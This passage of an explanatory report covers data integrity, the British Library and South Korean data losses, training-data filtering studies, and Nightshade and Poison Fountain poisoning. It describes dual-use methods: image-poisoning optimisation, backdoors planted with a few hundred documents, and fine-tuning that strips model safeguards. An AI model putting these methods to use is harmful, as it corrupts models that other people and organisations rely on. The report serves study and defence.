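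The NSA and its partners recommend that maintainers of address lists publish a checksum for every item and that developers discard any item that fails the check. They also recommend that maintainers revisit the addresses periodically and remove or flag anything that has changed. For sites such as Wikipedia, they repeat the proposals to randomise the order of copying or to allow time for review before releasing a snapshot. They warn that reviewers may still miss subtle edits that look valid to a person but affect a model.

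Once the data are in an organisation's own storage, the guidance recommends signing the original version and having anyone who changes the data sign the revision. If someone permanently resizes or crops an image, they should store the result as a new entry and document the change. This avoids false alarms from harmless changes, at least those the organisation makes itself. Before each training run, the developer should verify the database's certificate and, if the check fails, stop the run and audit the whole database.

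These measures don't work for data that a developer collects directly from the open web, because there is no trusted original to compute a checksum from. The guidance suggests accepting a picture and its caption only if the same pair appears on many different websites, so that an adversary would have to control many of them. This would also exclude every genuine picture that appears on only one site. The guidance advises organisations that lack the resources to vet web-crawled data not to use it until better ways of establishing trust exist.

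## Destroyed and locked data at the British Library and in South Korea

An adversary who can't usefully replace data may still be able to destroy them or lock the owner out. Two recent incidents show what losing data and recovering them can involve, although neither involved machine learning. Criminals attacked the British Library for money in October 2023, and an accidental fire destroyed a South Korean government drive in September 2025.

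### How the attackers got into the Library

On the morning of Saturday 28 October 2023, a member of the British Library's technology team could not get onto the network. A criminal group called Rhysida had attacked the Library with ransomware, software that encrypts files so that the owner can't read them without a key, which the attackers offer to sell. The fullest public account is the Library's own review, *Learning lessons from the cyber-attack*, published in March 2024.

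The Library cannot be certain how the attackers got in, because they deleted logs and destroyed servers. Its investigators found the first sign of them on a server that outside contractors and the Library's IT administrators used for remote access. The attackers had most likely obtained the password of an account with special privileges, perhaps by tricking its owner or by guessing repeatedly. Logging in to the server did not require a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. The Library had introduced that check for email and other cloud services in 2020, but left out its own servers for reasons of cost and practicality. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, is more definite about the cause. In its *Statement on British Library's 2023 ransomware attack* (2025), it attributes the escalation to an administrator account without this check.

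The attackers had been on the network for at least two days by then, and staff had almost caught them. Just after midnight on 26 October, monitoring software blocked suspicious activity and alerted the security manager. Engineers studied the logs, found nothing obviously malicious, reset a password and unblocked the account the same day. Early on 28 October, 440 gigabytes of data left the network, but the Library's internet provider noticed this only when it looked back after the attack. The Library recognised a major incident within hours of the attackers starting to lock and destroy data.

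The attackers copied about 600 gigabytes, or just under half a million documents. They took whole sections of some departments' drives and searched the rest for file names containing words such as "passport". The Library refused to pay a ransom, so the attackers put the documents up for auction and later published them. They also encrypted or destroyed much of the Library's server estate. Doing this required privileged access, but no knowledge of what the collections contained. Laptops and desktop computers had newer protection that stopped the encryption, and email and payroll kept working because they ran on outside cloud services.

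### Intact data and no machines to put them on

By December 2023, the Library had confirmed that it had undamaged backups of its digital collections and catalogue records, but some services took almost three years to return.

| Service | Returned | Time after the attack | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main catalogue | January 2024 | 11 weeks | Online ordering |
| All printed collections | By October 2024 | About a year | – |
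| E-books and e-journals, at partner libraries | March 2025 | 17 months | Anything received after the attack |
| E-books and e-journals, at the British Library | April 2026 | 29 months | Anything received after the attack |
| Records of doctoral theses | July 2026 | 32 months | Full texts, which other sites may hold |
| UK Web Archive | October 2026 | 36 months | Anything archived after December 2022 |

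Fine Books & Collections' *British Library Cyber Attack* (2024) reported the return of the printed collections. The British Library announced the later steps in notices such as *Electronic legal deposit material available* (2026) and *EThOS records restored* (2026).

The delay had several causes. The Library first had to build new servers and a safer network. Many of its old programs, including the main system for managing the collections, would not run on the new machines or were no longer supported by their makers. Staff also had to check each dataset before restoring it, since an intruder who can destroy files can also alter them. In November, Westmore (2024) reported in *Electronic Legal Deposit* that the Library had scanned its electronic books and journals for viruses and found them intact. Readers at the Library itself then waited another 17 months, mostly for a working system to read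 them on.

The web archive is the part of the Library most like language models' training data. It holds copies of millions of British websites, collected over more than two decades. According to the British Library's *UK Web Archive restored* (2026), the Library recovered the data but had to rebuild the systems for accessing it from scratch. EOSC EU Node's *Use Case The British Library* reports that, in July 2026, the Library still expected to need about another year to restore the login service that connects its staff to outside platforms.

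Other archives have recovered much faster. After attackers flooded the Internet Archive with traffic, which makes a site unreachable but destroys nothing, a read-only version came back in almost six days, according to Tweakers' *Internet Archive is week na hack weer online*. AO3, a fan fiction site with nearly 19 million works, was offline for more than two weeks after a security incident, according to Hassan's *Fan fiction site AO3 returns after security incident*. Its volunteers said they had lost no data.

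The Library's costs are uncertain. It told Civil Society that it had spent an extra £600,000 and lost roughly £1 million in income by the end of March 2024 (*British Library to renew entire IT system*, 2024). An early estimate in *British Library puts catalogue back online after 2023 cyber attack* (Walfisz, 2024) was as high as £7 million. The National Audit Office's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly* said the Library expected to spend many times the £600,000. The Library would have spent some of that money on new systems anyway, because it had already set aside funds to replace its old ones.

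The Library kept copying websites during the recovery, about 170 terabytes in a year, according to the British Library's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* (2025). But it also found gaps in its digital collecting that it still has to fill, a further loss that no backup could prevent. If a web page appeared and vanished during a gap, the Library can get it only from someone else who saved a copy.

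### A government drive without a backup

The South Korean fire broke out in late September 2025 at a data centre in Daejeon that runs computers for ministries and local governments. It burned 384 battery packs, according to TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*. BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services* reports that the fire destroyed 96 systems and that operators shut down another 551 to protect them from the heat.

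One of the 96 was G-Drive, a shared online drive that held 858 terabytes of officials' work files. Reports of the number of users range from 125,000 to 750,000. *South Korea* (2025), a reposted news report, puts it at nearly 191,000, which would mean about 4.5 gigabytes each. It adds that the government had advised officials since 2018 to save their work on the drive instead of their own computers, and that nobody had ever backed up the drive externally. On 2 October, the government said the drive would be difficult to recover because it had no backup, according to Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*.

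An unnamed source said that G-Drive was too large to back up. Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way* calls this puzzling, since 858 terabytes is not much for a data centre. The British Library's web archiving produces about that much data in five years. G-Drive's size can't have ruled out a backup, though it may have made one expensive.

BEST Magazine and TechRadar both say the other 95 destroyed systems had backups. But Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*, citing data from a member of parliament's office, reports that none of the 96 had server disaster recovery, a second set of machines ready to take over straight away. It also questions an official claim that the centre backed up more than 60% of its systems every day.

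By 4 October, only 17.8% of services were back online, and Tom's Hardware reported that a full recovery should take about a month. The fire had destroyed only 15% of the affected systems, so operators had probably switched off most of the systems that were still offline. Officials also struggled to work out which files were gone. An unverified forum post by bil-sabab (2025) describes them searching local computers, emails and printed papers for copies. Anyone who had followed the advice to keep everything on the drive would have had fewer such copies.

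The Library kept its data but lost the machines and programs needed to use them, which set it back years. South Korea could buy new machines but could not recover files whose only copies had burned.

### What a machine learning system would lose

A finished model no longer uses its training data, so if someone erased a spam filter's training emails, the filter would keep sorting mail as before. The loss would cause problems later, when the developer needed to retrain the filter because spammers had changed their wording, or wanted to build a better one.

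The loss would also make the model harder to audit, because a developer who suspected poisoning could no longer search the training records. An adversary might therefore use deletion to support subtle corruption, by planting a backdoor and then deleting the dataset to remove the evidence, much as Rhysida destroyed servers partly to cover its tracks.

Losing live input data has an immediate effect. A program that forecasts floods from river gauges can't forecast anything if the readings stop or an adversary jams the sensors. Some language models look up documents while answering a question. Those documents are input data, even if the developer also trained the model on them, so losing them would affect the system at the next question.

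A simple calculation shows how much the difference matters. Suppose a developer trains a new model every T days, loses the training data on a random day, and needs R days to restore them. The next training run is late only if it was due before the data came back. The average delay is

R² ÷ 2T if R is less than T, and R − T/2 otherwise

With a new model every 90 days, that gives:

| Time to restore the data | Chance that the next training run is late | Average delay to training | Outage if the lost data were live input |
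|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 11% | 0.6 days | 10 days |
| 30 days | 33% | 5 days | 30 days |
| 1 year | 100% | 320 days | 365 days |
| 3 years, as with the UK Web Archive | 100% | 1,050 days | 1,095 days |

Losing training data does little harm on average if the developer can restore them in a month. If restoration takes years, the loss is nearly as bad as losing input data, though the old model keeps running in the meantime. These averages assume that the adversary strikes at random. An adversary who knew the schedule could strike the day before a training run and lengthen the delay from 5 days to about 29.

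Input data can also become training data. Some systems, like those in the Japanese guide, learn from their own daily operation, so any outage would leave a gap in their records. The next model would have less data from that period to train on, and the gap would be permanent if nobody else had recorded the same events.

### Collecting the data again

Whether a lost dataset is replaceable depends on where it came from. A developer who loses a copy of public web pages can download most of them again or get them from another archive. Bingham (2024) suggested such alternatives to the Library's readers in *Making the most of web archives during UK Web Archive downtime*. But the new copy will differ from the old one. As Carlini and colleagues found with image lists, many files change within a few years, and some could now come from whoever bought an expired domain.

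Nobody can repeat measurements of a particular moment, however, such as a recording of last year's earthquake or a scan of a patient before an operation. Many ordinary work files can't be recreated either, as South Korea found. An adversary who wants denial to last would therefore look for data that exist in one place and describe something that is over, rather than a large public dataset with thousands of copies.

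### Backups, detection and time

Backups protect data only if one event can't destroy all of them. If each of two copies has a 1% chance of loss in a given year, and the chances are independent, the owner loses both in that year with probability

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

If both copies sit in the same building, or the same stolen password opens both, the chance of losing both is close to 1% again. For this reason, the National Audit Office's *Cyber security and resilience* (2025) tells the committees that oversee public bodies to ask whether an attacker could compromise or destroy the backups too. The British Library planned to keep some copies off site, some disconnected from the network, and some in a form that nobody can alter. It also advised other institutions to rehearse losing all their systems at once, because plans for losing one system at a time rely on the others still working.

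A backup offers less protection against subtle corruption, because it helps only if it predates the first false record. With denial, the last good copy is usually the most recent one. For either kind of attack, the harm lasts for

time until someone notices + time to restore

The Library detected its attack within a few hours but took nearly three years to restore its web archive. fast16 may have gone undetected for years before recovery could begin. An owner with separate copies, spare machines and up-to-date software can recover in days, and can find out how long recovery takes by practising. Destroying that owner's training data would achieve very little. But if an owner were as unprepared as the Library was in 2023, an intruder with a single privileged password could do more lasting damage than most carefully calculated attacks on training data, although the victim would know the same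 day.

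## Removing biology texts from a language model's training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) measured what a gap in the training data does to a model. They trained language models from scratch with and without texts about dangerous biology, and also tried adding falsified texts on the same subject. The British Library and South Korean government cases can't show this effect because neither institution was training a model on the data it lost.

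The researchers removed the data for safety, hoping that a model would be harder to misuse if it had never learned the subject. Developers usually make a finished model refuse dangerous questions or suppress what it knows. But anyone can download and change the parameters of an open-weight model, and a few hundred steps of further training can typically undo these safeguards. EleutherAI, one of the groups behind the study, argues in its blog post *Deep Ignorance* that such suppression is only plausible where users reach the model through an interface that the developer monitors.

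### A word list and a classifier

The full filter has two stages. The first searches every training document for 6,178 technical terms and flags any document that contains at least two. To build the list, the researchers had a language model extract technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers on the sensitive subject, then kept the terms that were typical of those papers. The second stage is a classifier, a smaller language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, which estimates the probability that each flagged document is about the sensitive subject. The filter discards a document if any part of it scores above about 1%.

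The strong filter skips the classifier and discards every document the word list flags. It removed 8.42% of the documents from the main phase of training, about 34.5 million out of 410 million, and 9.36% from a shorter final phase that used more scientific text. The weak filter also used only the word list in the main phase, but in the final phase it used the classifier to choose which flagged documents to remove. It removed 4.96% of the documents in that phase and replaced them with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared.

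The word list discards a lot of harmless text. In a test on labelled documents, it caught 98% of the sensitive ones, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. That share is probably higher on the web, because over a third of the test documents were sensitive and such texts are much rarer online. A two-stage filter that required at least a 50% probability that a document was sensitive removed 0.94% of the main-phase documents. If that is roughly the true share of sensitive texts, the strong filter discarded about eight harmless documents for every sensitive one and still missed around 70,000 sensitive ones.

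### Scores with and without the missing texts

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in the main phase and 50 billion in the final one. To reach the same total, the filtered models trained on slightly more than one pass through their remaining text. Any difference between the models should therefore come from which texts were missing, not from the amount of training.

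The researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. The unfiltered model scored 52.79%. However, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped those 405. They also made a second version in which the model doesn't see the options. Instead, they calculate how likely the model is to produce each of the four answers and count the most likely one as its choice. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

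| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, options shown | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| Biology, options hidden | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 76.44% | 75.73% | 76.88% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.08% | 47.29% | 54.05% |
| Plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 55.75% | 55.90% | 55.78% |

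With the options hidden, the strong filter reduced the model to guessing. With the options shown, the model lost less than half of its lead over guessing:

(42.97 − 35.37) ÷ (42.97 − 25) ≈ 42%

Some of the remaining lead may come from skill at multiple-choice tests. On the 405 questions that other models could answer blind, the strongly filtered model still scored 49%. To check whether filtered models did worse simply because they had seen fewer tests of this kind, the researchers trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on about 99,000 extra multiple-choice documents. Both scores rose by about two points, leaving the gap unchanged.

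The general scores barely changed. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and MMLU includes some biology. The weak filter's apparent gain on LAMBADA is probably largely due to chance, because the paper elsewhere reports 51.87% for the unfiltered model.

In Jagielski and colleagues' terms, this is substantial target damage with almost no collateral damage. If an adversary deleted the same documents, the model would still pass the usual general tests. Deletion can therefore be hard to notice if it is confined to one subject that the developer does not test. However, the unfiltered model had little knowledge to lose. With the options hidden, it scored 36%, while other open models of roughly similar size scored between 36% and 50%.

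The deletion also worked even though it was incomplete. Tens of thousands of sensitive documents may have passed the filter without teaching the model much, whereas 250 documents were enough to install a backdoor in the earlier experiment. This is probably because the poisoned documents all repeated one association, while the sensitive documents that remained covered thousands of separate facts.

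### Restoring the missing knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues tested how long the effect of filtering would last by training the finished models further on scientific papers about the missing subject. They report that the filtered models substantially resisted relearning it throughout the test, which ran for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. Safeguards added after training lasted less than a tenth as long. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes an unwanted subject. It soon failed even when the further training used only Wikipedia articles, which did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

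In an announcement by the University of Oxford, Casper said the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The paper itself is more cautious and concedes that 10,000 steps is not very much. It is a tiny amount compared with the original training:

305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.00055, or 0.055%

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, take a less favourable view of the same experiment. They say it shows that up to 10,000 training steps recover the lost performance, and they estimate that the computing would cost less than $100, assuming suitable texts are already available.

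O'Brien and colleagues expect getting the texts to be the main obstacle. The project behind their papers spent more than $200,000 on datasets and tests, and they think gathering good material could cost tens of thousands of dollars. The victim of a malicious deletion would face the same obstacle. A developer who still had copies, or could get them from someone else, could probably fill the gap with a little more training instead of starting again. If the only copies were gone, as with South Korea's G-Drive, cheap computing would not help.

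A faster remedy is to supply the missing information along with the question. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, because they could still use information that was missing from their training data. This is a weakness when filtering is meant as a safeguard, but it would give the victim of an attack a useful stopgap, because a system that looks up documents could keep answering questions while the developer prepared a new model.

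### Later tests on medicine and proteins

*Deep Ignorance* tested one subject and one size of model. Later studies also found that filtering removes knowledge, but they reached different conclusions about how hard that knowledge is to restore.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, either by discarding whole training documents or by removing only the medical words and phrases inside them. An unfiltered model could match the largest document-filtered model on medical text with about a thirtieth of the compute, and the largest model trained without the medical words with about one seven-thousandth. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models, which is some evidence that the result would hold beyond 6.9 billion parameters.

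Their results on durability are less impressive. For the largest models, undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many tokens as undoing a common safeguard added after training, while undoing the removal of individual words took 13 times as many. *Deep Ignorance*, which discarded whole documents, reported a more than tenfold advantage, but it used a different test and compared filtering with a different safeguard.

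In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also studied medicine, discarding the documents with the most medical content until they had removed 20% of the training tokens. Their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data, about 3,000 times fewer than the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. The two figures measure different kinds of recovery, because a model can probably get better at predicting medical prose by picking up its style and vocabulary, without learning enough facts to answer questions.

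Glarou and Jaggi then tried to make the ignorance last longer. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents they had removed:

new parameters = old parameters + step size × gradient of the loss

The plus sign makes the model worse at predicting those documents. Combined with filtering, this raised the number of tokens needed for recovery about twentyfold, to 2.09 million, with little effect on general performance. That was still only 0.01% of the number of tokens used in the original training.

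Maiwald and colleagues studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. Filtering viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving those proteins and left other performance largely intact. The effect again grew with model size, up to 3 billion parameters. But further training on the missing sequences restored the performance with at most about $80 of computing, and the researchers conclude that the safeguard is not durable. The missing data were easy to obtain, which fits the view that access to the data matters more than the cost of training.

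*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) adds the theoretical objection that a model that has learned nothing from the excluded data could still learn from them quickly later.

Filtering also seems to prevent only certain kinds of learning. O'Brien and colleagues tested another team's 1.7-billion-parameter models, which had trained on data without toxic and otherwise harmful text. Those models were only slightly harder to retrain to behave harmfully than models trained on unfiltered data, and examples in the prompt misled them more easily. The researchers suggest that models learn precise facts from a small share of the documents, while a general tendency, such as willingness to comply with a harmful request, doesn't depend on precise knowledge. An adversary could probably remove a model's knowledge of a subject more easily than its general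 tendencies.

### Missing knowledge compared with false knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues reasoned that if removing true information made a model hard to retrain, also teaching it false information should make retraining even harder. Anthropic's alignment team had already used artificial documents to change a model's beliefs in a proof of concept. So O'Brien and colleagues had the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the 24,453 sensitive papers in two ways.

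The mildly falsified version was meant to look plausible to a non-expert. It kept common knowledge intact but changed numbers, names and technical terms in the advanced material, sometimes to invented words. The strongly falsified version kept the main subject of each paragraph but replaced the rest with loosely related school biology, which made the text partly nonsensical. The researchers mixed each version into the final training phase of a model whose earlier training data had gone through the strong filter. They then repeated the earlier biology tests and further training.

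The false documents did not help much. On the multiple-choice test, they seemed to make the models slightly slower to learn the true material during further training. Against the other attacks they did not help, and they sometimes made it easier to retrain or prompt the models into giving correct answers. They often raised the filtered models' biology scores, the opposite of the intended effect. The paper charts these results without exact figures. The researchers called the outcome negative because they found no compelling evidence that adding false documents worked better than filtering alone.

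They offer two explanations. Even false papers are full of biological language, which may have taught the models enough about the field to guess better on the tests. The rewriting also treated each paper separately, so the falsehoods were not consistent across papers. Like the random labels in the image experiments, errors that differ from paper to paper don't teach the model any particular falsehood.

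The test also left little room for false documents to do better than filtering. A model that knows nothing scores 25% by guessing, and the strongly filtered model already scored 24.44% with the options hidden. False beliefs would lower the score further only if they matched one of the wrong options. A model that had learned an invented name would not find it among the four answers and would have to guess. False documents could therefore show an advantage mainly by slowing down later learning.

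A second attempt at falsification, on the models trained without toxic text, also failed. The researchers rewrote harmful answers to comply with the request but give useless information, then trained the models on them. This barely reduced harmful compliance. Both attempts used the same language model to rewrite one text at a time, so they provide little evidence about falsehoods that someone has carefully made consistent with one another. The later studies of medicine and proteins concentrate on missing data and don't resolve that question.

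The comparison supports the claim that, for an adversary who wants a model to be ignorant of a subject, withholding data is simpler and more effective than corrupting it. Filtering out documents with a word list caused nearly all of the loss of knowledge, and rewriting thousands of papers to make them false added almost nothing. But every model trained on false documents was also trained without most of the true ones. The researchers did not train a model on the full dataset plus the false papers, which is the situation an outsider who can only add documents would face.

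Falsification can also serve to make a model give dangerous answers, which these tests did not measure because they score all wrong answers the same. In the NYU Langone study, false statements made medical errors more likely even though the true statements were still in the data. Missing knowledge can lead to false answers too. One of the medically ignorant models that Rathi and Radford trained produced the statement "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". But an adversary who deletes data cannot choose which errors the model will make.

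### Who could delete a whole subject

The researchers could remove 34.5 million documents because they controlled the dataset. An outsider could not, since the documents came from a vast number of websites and each site's owner could withhold only the documents on that site. An insider might need to change only the word list. Developers already filter their data for quality and safety, so a few extra terms could pass for routine maintenance.

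A developer can guard against this by reviewing changes to the filter as carefully as changes to the training code, and by recording how many documents each rule discards. Testing the finished model on each subject separately would also help, because the strongly filtered model's average general score was only about half a point below the unfiltered model's. A developer that has kept the discarded documents can restore them and train the model further if someone notices which subject is missing.

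## Artists and website owners: poisoning their work or blocking crawlers

Website owners decide what their own sites send to crawlers, the programs that collect pages for AI developers, though no single owner can remove a subject from the web. Many artists and publishers object to companies training models on their work without permission or payment. They can withhold the work or supply a version that damages the model. Because they have both options, their experience allows a fairly direct comparison of the two.

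Artists and website owners have different aims. An illustrator may only want her own pictures left out of training data, while a publisher may be glad to license its archive for a fee. Some campaigners want AI models in general to get worse.

### How Nightshade changes a picture

Nightshade is a free program that makes small changes to a picture so that a model trained on it learns a false association. It attacks text-to-image models, which learn from captioned pictures to produce new pictures from written requests (Shan, Ding and colleagues, *Nightshade*, 2023).

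The attack relies on most subjects being rare in the training data. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, more than 92% of nouns are each associated with less than 0.04% of the pictures, or 240,000. To change what a model draws for the prompt "dog", an adversary only has to outweigh the pictures of dogs and similar animals, not the whole collection.

The researchers began with a crude version, giving pictures of cats captions about dogs. They trained three existing models further on 100,000 new pictures each, with the false pairs mixed in. With 1,000 false pairs for a subject, the models drew the wrong thing more than 90% of the time. But a program that checks whether captions fit their pictures caught 89% of the false pairs and wrongly flagged 10% of the clean ones.

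Nightshade needs fewer pictures because they all teach the same lesson. Ordinary photographs of dogs differ in pose, background and lighting, so their pulls on the model's parameters partly cancel. Nightshade starts from typical cats that an image model has generated, which pull in nearly the same direction. It then hides the cats. It takes a real photograph of a dog and searches for a faint change that makes the model's internal description of the photograph, a list of numbers called its features, resemble the features of a cat:

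minimise the distance between the features of (dog photograph + change) and the features of the generated cat, while keeping the visible change below a fixed limit

A person sees a picture of a dog with a correct caption, but a model trained on such pictures learns to connect the word "dog" with cat-like features. Preparing each picture took an average of 94 seconds on a GPU.

### What a hundred pictures can do

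Shan and colleagues tested 121 subjects, including objects and art styles. They counted a failure when an image classifier assigned the model's picture to a class other than the one requested. Clean models failed less than 8% of the time. About 50 altered pictures raised the failure rate to between 70% and 80%, and 200 raised it above 84%. The attack still worked at least 72% of the time when they prepared 200 pictures using a different model from the one they attacked.

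Rewording the request doesn't avoid the damage. When the researchers poisoned one subject with 100 pictures, requests for its closest relatives, such as "puppy" for "dog", failed 76% of the time, while requests for distant subjects failed only 5% of the time. More training on clean data helped little. A model poisoned with 500 pictures still failed 84% of the time after training on another 200,000 clean ones.

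In these tests, the 100 altered pictures competed with far fewer than 600 million others. If "dog" goes with about 0.1% of pictures, as it does in the large collections, an update of 100,000 contains about 100 of them. The altered pictures may therefore have been as numerous as the clean ones in that update, although the model had learned about dogs earlier from far more.

The researchers also trained a model from scratch and found that the number of altered pictures needed grew in proportion to the clean ones, at about 2% of the clean pictures on the subject and related subjects. The three existing models had originally learned from an average of 986,000 such pictures per subject. If the same proportion held at that scale, poisoning one subject from the start would take

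0.02 × 986,000 ≈ 20,000 pictures

That extends the result well beyond what the researchers tested, but it shows why we shouldn't expect Nightshade to behave like the 250 poisoned documents. Unlike a rare trigger phrase, the word "dog" appears in many clean examples, which compete with the poisoned ones.

With 100 altered pictures for each of 250 subjects, one model's output deteriorated even on subjects that nobody had targeted. Its score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, rose from 15.0 to 39.6, compared with 49.4 for random noise. This took 25,000 altered pictures, or 20% of the training data if the update again contained 100,000 clean ones, though Shan and colleagues call it a moderate number of attacks. Similar damage to the model trained from scratch took 500 subjects, or 50,000 altered pictures added to a million others. Artists would have to take part on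 a very large scale to ruin a model this way.

Artists have shown some interest in poisoning their work. People downloaded the poisoning tool Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days, though nobody knows how many altered pictures have reached a company's training data. Shan confirmed to The Markup (2023) that the tool does not affect pictures companies have already collected.

### Removing the changes

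Anyone who can download Nightshade can also study it. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, used protection programs to produce their own altered pictures, then trained a model to recognise the typical patterns. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), a separate study that ran LightShed, explains that it gives each picture a detection score and estimates the change that the protection program made. It then subtracts the estimate:

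cleaned picture = altered picture − estimated change

LightShed detected 99.98% of pictures altered by Nightshade and flagged no clean ones. At that rate, two altered pictures in 10,000 get through, so artists would have to upload about 500,000 altered pictures of the same subject to get 100 past the filter. This assumes that a company runs such a filter on everything it collects, and that LightShed does as well on pictures from the open web as it did in the tests.

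Shan and colleagues tested several defences against Nightshade, and none reduced the attack's success by more than six percentage points. For instance, discarding the pictures with the highest loss missed more than half of the altered ones. The researchers left open whether a filter tailored to Nightshade would do better, and LightShed's results suggest that it does.

Nightshade's developers also had an answer ready in case someone detected the altered pictures. If a company discards every altered picture, Nightshade works as a "do-not-train" mark, which is all that many artists want. This argument fails if a program can remove the changes, because the company can then train on the cleaned picture. According to MediaNama (2024), the developers cautioned from the start that Nightshade was unlikely to stay future-proof.

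The University of Cambridge says the researchers behind LightShed want artists to know about the weaknesses of such protection. *Are Existing Image Protections Already Obsolete?* reports that ordinary image-editing models can erase several related kinds of protection, including invisible watermarks, so specialised tools may not be necessary. Artists also have to choose a protection when they upload a picture, and a company can keep that picture and clean it years later with a better program.

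### Deterrence or sabotage

Nightshade's developers say they want to raise the cost of training on unlicensed data, not to break models. Shan told The Markup that he hoped the tool would give companies and artists a reason to work together. On this view, poisoning enforces an artist's refusal, because it harms only companies that take pictures without permission.

AI companies generally maintain that they may train on work that anyone can view online. Some critics consider poisoning illegitimate, and Breen reports in *This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models* that some people compare Nightshade to illegal hacking. The comparison is imperfect, since the artist doesn't break into anything and the company chooses to collect the picture. But a poisoned model also fails for customers who had no part in that choice, and a poisoned picture can affect researchers who never knew the artist's wishes as well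 as companies that ignored them.

Sarah Andersen, an artist suing Stability AI and other companies, wanted Ben Zhao, one of Nightshade's developers, to examine the companies' confidential data as an expert. Magistrate Judge Cisneros refused, finding that his work was "in functional competition with Defendants" because it makes their models less reliable. The ruling did not address whether poisoning is lawful. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Stability AI defendants oppose Andersen's attempt to reverse ruling* (2025), Stability AI pointed out that Zhao had co-authored a paper on Hemlock, a newer poisoning tool, while the case was under way.

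The TechRadar opinion piece *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* raises a different objection. Large AI companies filter their data extensively, so poison might do more harm to the narrower systems that hospitals and banks use, which often have fewer checks. This is plausible for systems that learn from web data, but the piece gives no example.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain became public in January 2026. Its organisers want to damage language models and do not claim to protect particular works. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* explains that they ask website owners to add links that lead crawlers to corrupted text. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) says that the corrupted pages probably contain faulty code and that five people are involved. Futurism repeats a claim, made by a source to The Register, that the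 members work for major US AI companies.

The experiment with 250 poisoned documents inspired Poison Fountain but is weak support for the project's aim. The backdoor did nothing without its trigger, whereas Poison Fountain's organisers want models to do worse on everyday requests. Working code vastly outnumbers the faulty code, and unless the faults follow a pattern, they may partly cancel out, like the random labels in the image experiments. The pages must also get past the kind of filtering that removed most planted comments in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*.

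There is no public evidence that Poison Fountain has made any commercial model worse. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) notes that nobody had previously measured the output of such text and code tools, let alone their effect on a model. The study collected Poison Fountain's output from a public address. An AI company could do the same and train a filter on it, much as Foerster and colleagues did with altered pictures. Blocking the address alone would not be enough, because another program, Miasma, lets a website pass on Poison Fountain's text as its own.

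Some website owners instead use tarpits, which waste a crawler's time by feeding it generated pages. The tarpit Nepenthes generates text with a Markov generator, which picks each word based on which words tend to follow the previous ones in a sample. If a company filters out the nonsense, the tarpit has still kept the crawler away from the real pages, so it has withheld data more than poisoned it.

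### Asking crawlers to stay away, and stopping them

The simplest way to withhold a website from AI companies is to edit robots.txt, a text file that lists which crawlers should avoid which pages. Compliance is voluntary, and a crawler that ignores the file can still download everything. Bloomberg Government's *Websites Turn to Charging AI Scrapers They've Struggled to Block* quotes one source saying that most scraping bots now ignore robots.txt, and notes that it has no legal weight. Some site owners have therefore added bans to their terms of use, which may give them grounds to sue. Shan and colleagues observe that large companies have promised to respect robots.txt, that smaller ones have little reason to, and that outsiders have no reliable way to tell who complies.

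Site owners quickly began using robots.txt against AI companies. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Data Provenance Initiative, examined about 14,000 web domains that supply common training datasets. Between 2023 and 2024, robots.txt came to restrict at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of use restricted 45% of the text in C4. These figures show what site owners had asked for by 2024, not whether companies complied, and companies could still use copies they had made earlier.

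Enforced blocking works even if the crawler does not cooperate. Many websites route their traffic through a reverse proxy, a server that receives every request before the site does and can refuse it. In July 2025, Cloudflare, which runs such servers for a large share of the web, began blocking known AI crawlers by default for new customers and started testing a system for charging crawlers for access. A company that is refused the text can then negotiate to pay for it.

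A proxy can block only the crawlers it recognises. Most large companies' crawlers announce their names, but others can pose as ordinary visitors or use addresses the proxy doesn't know. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), whose team included two of Nightshade's developers, point out that few existing measures can resist a determined, well-resourced adversary. Blocking also doesn't protect copies on other sites, such as a picture a fan has reposted.

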